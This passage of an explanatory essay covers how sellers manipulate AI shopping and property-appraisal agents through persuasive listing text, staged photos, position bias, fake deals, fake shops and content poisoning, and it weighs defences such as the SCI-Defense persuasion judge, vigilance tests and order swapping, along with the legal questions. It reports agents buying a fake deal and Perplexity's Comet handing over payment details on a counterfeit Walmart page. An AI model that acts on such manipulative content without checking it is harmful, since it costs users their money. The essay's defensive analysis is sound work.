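Researchers could measure the risk of the editor erasing defects by adding stains, cracks and scratches to 100 photographs and counting how many of these defects remain after each pass. Extra passes reduce the effect of staging but give the editor more chances to erase a defect, so the right number of passes depends on both effects.

The number of edits grows quickly with the number of products when pictures are matched in pairs. Eight products make 28 pairs, and three passes over both pictures in every pair would take 168 edits. Converting all eight pictures to one common style would take only 24. An appraisal agent valuing a single flat has no second picture to match, so its developer would have to supply a reference style.

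### Scoring a listing for persuasion

Paraphrasing every listing in neutral prose applies the same idea to text and has a similar drawback, because it changes honest listings too. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the listings with the most forceful arguments. In one of its examples, a car hose moved from tenth place to first after its seller added a first-person story about trying several brands, finding fault with named rivals and settling on this one.

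SCI-Defense has a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, social proof, scarcity or urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads the reader to a verdict. The instructions give the judge a harmless and a manipulative example of each. "4.3 stars, 500 ratings" should score low and "everyone is switching" high. The five scores $s_j$ combine into

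$$S=\max\Big(\sum_j w_js_j,\;b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)$$

where $w_j$ are fixed weights and $m$ is the highest of the five scores. The second term applies only when $m$ is at least 0.65. The hose's narrative scored 0.9, so $b=0.65$, which is above the threshold of 0.55. A listing whose strongest device scores 0.8 gets 0.59 and is also over the line, while 0.7 gives 0.53 and usually passes. In practice one forceful device decides the matter, and the platform can tell the seller which one it was.

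Two simpler checks look for garbled text and for listings that claim to be relevant to everything. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. The table shows how often it flagged different kinds of text on Amazon products.

| What the seller wrote | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Customer-style review, refined by repeated attempts | 100% |
| Step-by-step argument, refined by repeated attempts | 97.5% |
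| Added appeals to authority, or fake popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| A more confident tone | 2.1% |
| Repeated keywords | 1.9% |
| A list of every possible use | 0.8% |
| Honest rewording for clarity or fluency | 1.7% |
| Original listing | 1.4% |

Across Amazon and a smaller set of ordinary web pages, SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the step-by-step arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. On a subset of the Amazon attacks, paraphrasing all listings or cutting them to 500 characters blocked about as many attacks as SCI-Defense. However, paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

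A simple length check caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews at a similar false-alarm rate. The attacks had a median length of 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest text. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of honest text, the length check became useless. SCI-Defense still ranked most of them as more suspicious than honest listings, but at its normal threshold it barely reduced their success. The shortened attacks were also weaker, reaching the top three in at most 19% of cases instead of 51%.

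Most listings on a large site are presumably honest, so even a false-alarm rate of 1.4% would wrongly flag many of them. If one listing in 100 contained an attack like the first two in the table, only about 42% of the flags would be correct, and a catalogue of a million listings would produce nearly 14,000 false alarms. Rewording the judge's instructions also changed some borderline decisions, and in one test the verdict stayed the same across five scorings for only 71.7% of the texts. A platform that demotes sellers on this basis needs a way for them to appeal.

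The experiments used GPT-4o mini to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. A larger GPT-4o judge agreed with 98.9% of the decisions in a smaller sample, but it comes from the same model family. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who know the scoring rules. In *E-GEO*, an optimiser that had to avoid a questionable-content flag learned to write soberly, and the low rows of the table suggest that sober writing would also avoid detection here.

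SCI-Defense also addresses a different problem from the single sentences in the price-equivalent audit, such as the short endorsement "Recommended by audio experts" in an otherwise plain listing. A strict judge might flag that endorsement, but it would probably flag many honest listings too.

### Teaching a model to weigh advice

A model could instead read the persuasive text and give it the right weight. Psychologists call this vigilance, meaning attention to who is speaking and what they stand to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models for it in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* In simple experiments borrowed from psychology, the models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do. With realistic sponsored advertisements, their judgements followed a rational model of trust much less closely, partly because of distracting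 details. Reminding them of the advertiser's intentions and incentives brought their judgements considerably closer to the rational model.

*Under the Influence* (2026) measured vigilance in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One model played while another gave it advice that was either helpful or meant to make it fail. Models that were good at the puzzle were not always good at spotting bad advice, even when the instructions mentioned possible deception. The players tended to reason at greater length about malicious advice, yet some followed it anyway. A stronger shopping model may therefore be no more vigilant, and a long explanation doesn't show that it has detected the seller's manipulation.

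Measuring vigilance requires good advice as well as bad. A simple score is

$$v=P(\text{follow}\mid\text{good advice})-P(\text{follow}\mid\text{bad advice})$$

A model scores zero if it believes every seller ($1-1=0$) or ignores every seller ($0-0=0$). Training that rewarded only resistance to sales talk would push a model towards ignoring every seller, even one who truthfully says a backpack is waterproof. Training should include honest sellers who write badly and dishonest ones who write well, or the model may learn to distrust a style of writing.

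Reminders take fewer resources than training but are less dependable. A warning made GPT-4o less susceptible to false popularity claims, but an instruction to ignore position did not remove the top row's advantage.

### Swapping the order

Position can be dealt with outside the model. Suppose an agent prefers flat A to flat B by $d$ units of utility and adds a bonus of $\pi$ to whichever comes first. The log-odds of choosing A are

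$$d+\pi\ \text{ with A first},\qquad d-\pi\ \text{ with A second}$$

and their average is $d$. With $d=0.3$ and $\pi=1$, the agent chooses A 79% of the time when A comes first and 33% when it comes second. The average of the two, 56%, correctly shows a slight preference for A.

Rotating a list of eight products over eight runs puts each product in each position once. Random shuffles are a little better, because rotation keeps most neighbouring products together. MIT Media Lab notes that its ABxLab tool, which placed the persuasive sentences in an earlier experiment, works on existing websites because it edits a page's underlying code. A shopping service could use similar software to reorder products before its own agent reads the page.

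Swapping the order of the products helps little with a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always chose the first product in the price-equivalent audit. The swap reveals that the model has hardly any preference between the products, but the agent still needs another way to choose.

Swapping the order of the flats can't remove the effect of staging, because the staging stays with the flat. Suppose flat B's attributes are better by 0.2 units, but staging adds 0.5 to flat A. Then $d$ is 0.3 in favour of A, and averaging over both orders measures that mistaken preference more accurately.

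Asking an agent the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer can strengthen the effect of staging. If staging leads an agent to choose the staged flat 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent runs will choose it about 75% of the time, and one over 101 runs about 98%. Voting across different models helps when they have different weaknesses, such as when an invisible perturbation affects only some of them. It helps less with attractive photographs, since the pictures found by search swayed all nine models that Cherep and colleagues tested.

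The same software could delete cues as well as move products. Cherep and colleagues suggest explicit checks for irrelevant cues that shift decisions. An agent could choose once with the best-seller sentence and once without it. If the two choices differed, the decision depended on an unverified claim, and the agent could then check the claim or tell the user.

### False claims in ordinary listings

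None of these methods can determine whether a listing is true. If two flats have identical listings giving the floor area as 70 square metres, but one of them is actually 60, any procedure that reads only the listing receives the same input for both. It therefore can't distinguish them, however capable the model is. At best, it can estimate how often similar listings are false.

Detecting a seller's lie requires evidence the seller didn't write. Floor area may be in a land registry or tax record, and a building permit can confirm that a renovation took place. Software can check these records easily, but they may be out of date, and they don't cover most products or defects such as a damp wall.

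An independent inspection can find damp in a flat, but whether it is worth paying for depends on how much the buyer could lose. If one flat in five has damp that would take $30,000 off its value, a buyer who assumes that every flat is dry overpays by $6,000 on average, so a $500 inspection that reliably finds damp is well worth the money. The same inspection would not be worth buying for a $30 pair of headphones, because it would cost more than the headphones.

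For cheap goods, a seller's history gives some evidence of whether its claims are true. A shop with years of sales and few complaints has a reputation to lose by lying, unlike a week-old shop. But sellers can buy old accounts or fake reviews, and a good record shows only how the seller has behaved so far. *Visual investigation* (Katersky, Charalambous et al., 2026) found scores of online companies using AI to pose as struggling small businesses and charge more for lower-quality goods. A family history on a shop's own website is therefore very weak evidence about the seller.

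Returns and delayed payment reduce the profit from lying without requiring anyone to detect the lie in advance. Suppose a seller earns $60 when a buyer keeps a pair of worn shoes sold as new and loses $15 on each return. If a share $r$ of buyers send the shoes back, the average profit per sale is

$$60(1-r)-15r=60-75r$$

Lying stops being profitable when more than 80% of buyers return the shoes. Returns may reach that level when the seller lies about visible wear, but not when the lie is about something few buyers can check at home, such as how long a battery will last. Buyers also can't get a refund from a seller who has disappeared. A payment service can prevent this by holding the money until the buyer confirms that the goods are as described.

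### A fake deal and fake shops

In a test from 25 November 2026, Manic (2026), *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, which gives an idea of how often agents skip such checks. Only Claude Opus never bought it.

If the runs were divided evenly among the nine models, each had 684, and the eight other than Claude Opus bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus never bought it, which would put its true purchase rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence if its runs were independent. That limit applies only to the same deal under the same conditions, and a more convincing fake might have fooled the model.

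The 37% figure also depends on which models were tested and on what the tester considered obvious. Every run contained a trap, but real shoppers may rarely meet one, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents lose people's money. It does show that some models will complete a purchase that a quick check should have stopped.

Whole shops can be fake as well. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported on 26 November that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real online stores, and that shopping agents often can't tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo had identified 65 shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November. It also reports that Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular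 brands, and more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website.

That 18% combines fraud with lesser problems, since an invalid address may just be broken. An answer can also draw on a bad website without sending the buyer there, and Podqi has a commercial reason to highlight the problem. In one case that is hard to excuse, though, Perplexity sent people looking for Stussy clothes to us-stussy.com instead of the real site, stussy.com. It called us-stussy.com the brand's official website and recommended it for "guaranteed authentic items".

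A fake shop copies the brand's logo, pictures and descriptions, so everything on the page can look right to an agent, but the scammer can't copy the web address. An agent could keep a list of brands' confirmed addresses and suspect any other shop that claims to be official. New honest shops wouldn't be on the list, so the agent would need to check a new shop's company registration, its phone number and complaints on other sites. Spokeo recommends similar checks.

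Even a crude fake shop may fool a purchasing agent. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* describes an earlier test by the security company Guardio, which built a fake Walmart shop and told Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet completed the purchase and handed over financial details despite a clumsy logo and the wrong web address. Guardio's researchers had opened the fake page themselves, which may have led Comet to treat it as a site the user trusted. An agent that handles payments should still check the web address.

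Searching for a second opinion is also risky, because scammers can write that too. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that scammers build websites to appeal to AI systems and appear in their results, a practice that one expert calls "AI content poisoning". When Squire tested ChatGPT on a fake knitwear shop for *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, it repeated the shop's invented story and its urgency, but it also mentioned bad reviews and advised paying by credit card, which would have given a careful user some warning. *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, in Tom's Guide, describes how a reporter lost $150 on a swimsuit from a fake shop and now verifies any unfamiliar retailer that an AI tool suggests.

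### Rules on altered photographs

The law can make sellers supply some of the missing evidence. California's Assembly Bill 723, in force since 1 January 2026, requires estate agents, and anyone acting for them, to disclose when a picture in a property advertisement has been digitally altered. The disclosure must appear on or beside the picture, and the agent must also give access to the original, for example through a link or QR code.

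The law covers pictures in which software has added, removed or changed things such as furniture, walls, flooring, landscaping or the view from a window. It exempts common adjustments such as cropping, exposure and colour correction if they don't change how the property is represented. For the two-room flat, an estate agent would have to disclose a sofa added by AI, but not renting a real one, waiting for the sun or switching on the lamps. The law doesn't apply to owners who sell without an estate agent.

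The original photograph is more useful to an AI appraiser than the warning label because it shows the wall behind a virtual wardrobe, which image normalisation has to estimate. An appraisal agent could value the flat from the original and show the user the staged version. For this to work reliably, property sites would need to pass the label and the original to the agent in a standard form, since an agent reading a screenshot may never open the link.

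Elsewhere the rules are more general. The US National Association of Realtors requires its members to present a "true picture" in their advertising. The European Union's AI Act requires businesses to disclose some realistic pictures that AI has generated or manipulated. Its definition covers pictures of objects and places only if they falsely appear authentic "to a person". A photograph with an invisible perturbation still shows a person the real watch, so it fits that definition poorly.

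General consumer law has the same difficulty. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the point matters to their decision. European law likewise considers the effect on an average consumer. A false floor area would clearly count as deceptive under these tests, because it would mislead a person as well as an agent. Hidden instructions and perturbations may mislead only the agent, and so may fall outside the tests.

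A regulator could argue that misleading the agent misleads the consumer who relies on it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. This test doesn't require anyone to have believed something false, and a buyer can't reasonably avoid a pattern that people can't see.

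In September 2024 Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". She was announcing cases against companies that had used AI to deceive people or had made false claims about AI. Her statement doesn't settle whether deceiving someone's AI counts as deceiving that person.

### Who bears the loss

A buyer usually can't cancel a purchase just because software made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The user is therefore generally bound by an agent's poor choice, at least when the agent acted within its instructions.

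A buyer's protection depends more on the type of purchase and payment than on the use of AI. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, consumers can return most goods bought online from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. That right covers a backpack that an AI agent buys from an online shop, but not a home or a sale between private individuals.

ChatGPT's advice to pay the knitwear shop by credit card was sound. If a fake shop never delivers, an American who paid by credit card can dispute the charge, normally within 60 days of the statement. In the United Kingdom, the card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

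The rules for debit cards are less clear. American law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but it generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the payer access to the account. Lawmakers wrote that rule with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card. How it applies to an agent that obeys a scammer's hidden instruction isn't settled.

According to the headline of a TechCrunch report of 18 November, linked in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), more banks are telling customers who use AI agents that they are on their own, even if they get hacked. A bank can't remove protections that the law guarantees, but it can refuse a claim and leave the customer to contest it.

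There may be few court decisions for a while, because agents still spend little. Landymore reports that between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders, or 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it processed.

Truthful staging rarely gives the buyer a legal claim against anyone. If an agent overvalues the two-room flat because of a real sofa and real lamps, the owner has stated nothing false, and the buyer could have visited. Unless the company behind the agent has promised accurate valuations, the buyer will probably bear the loss.
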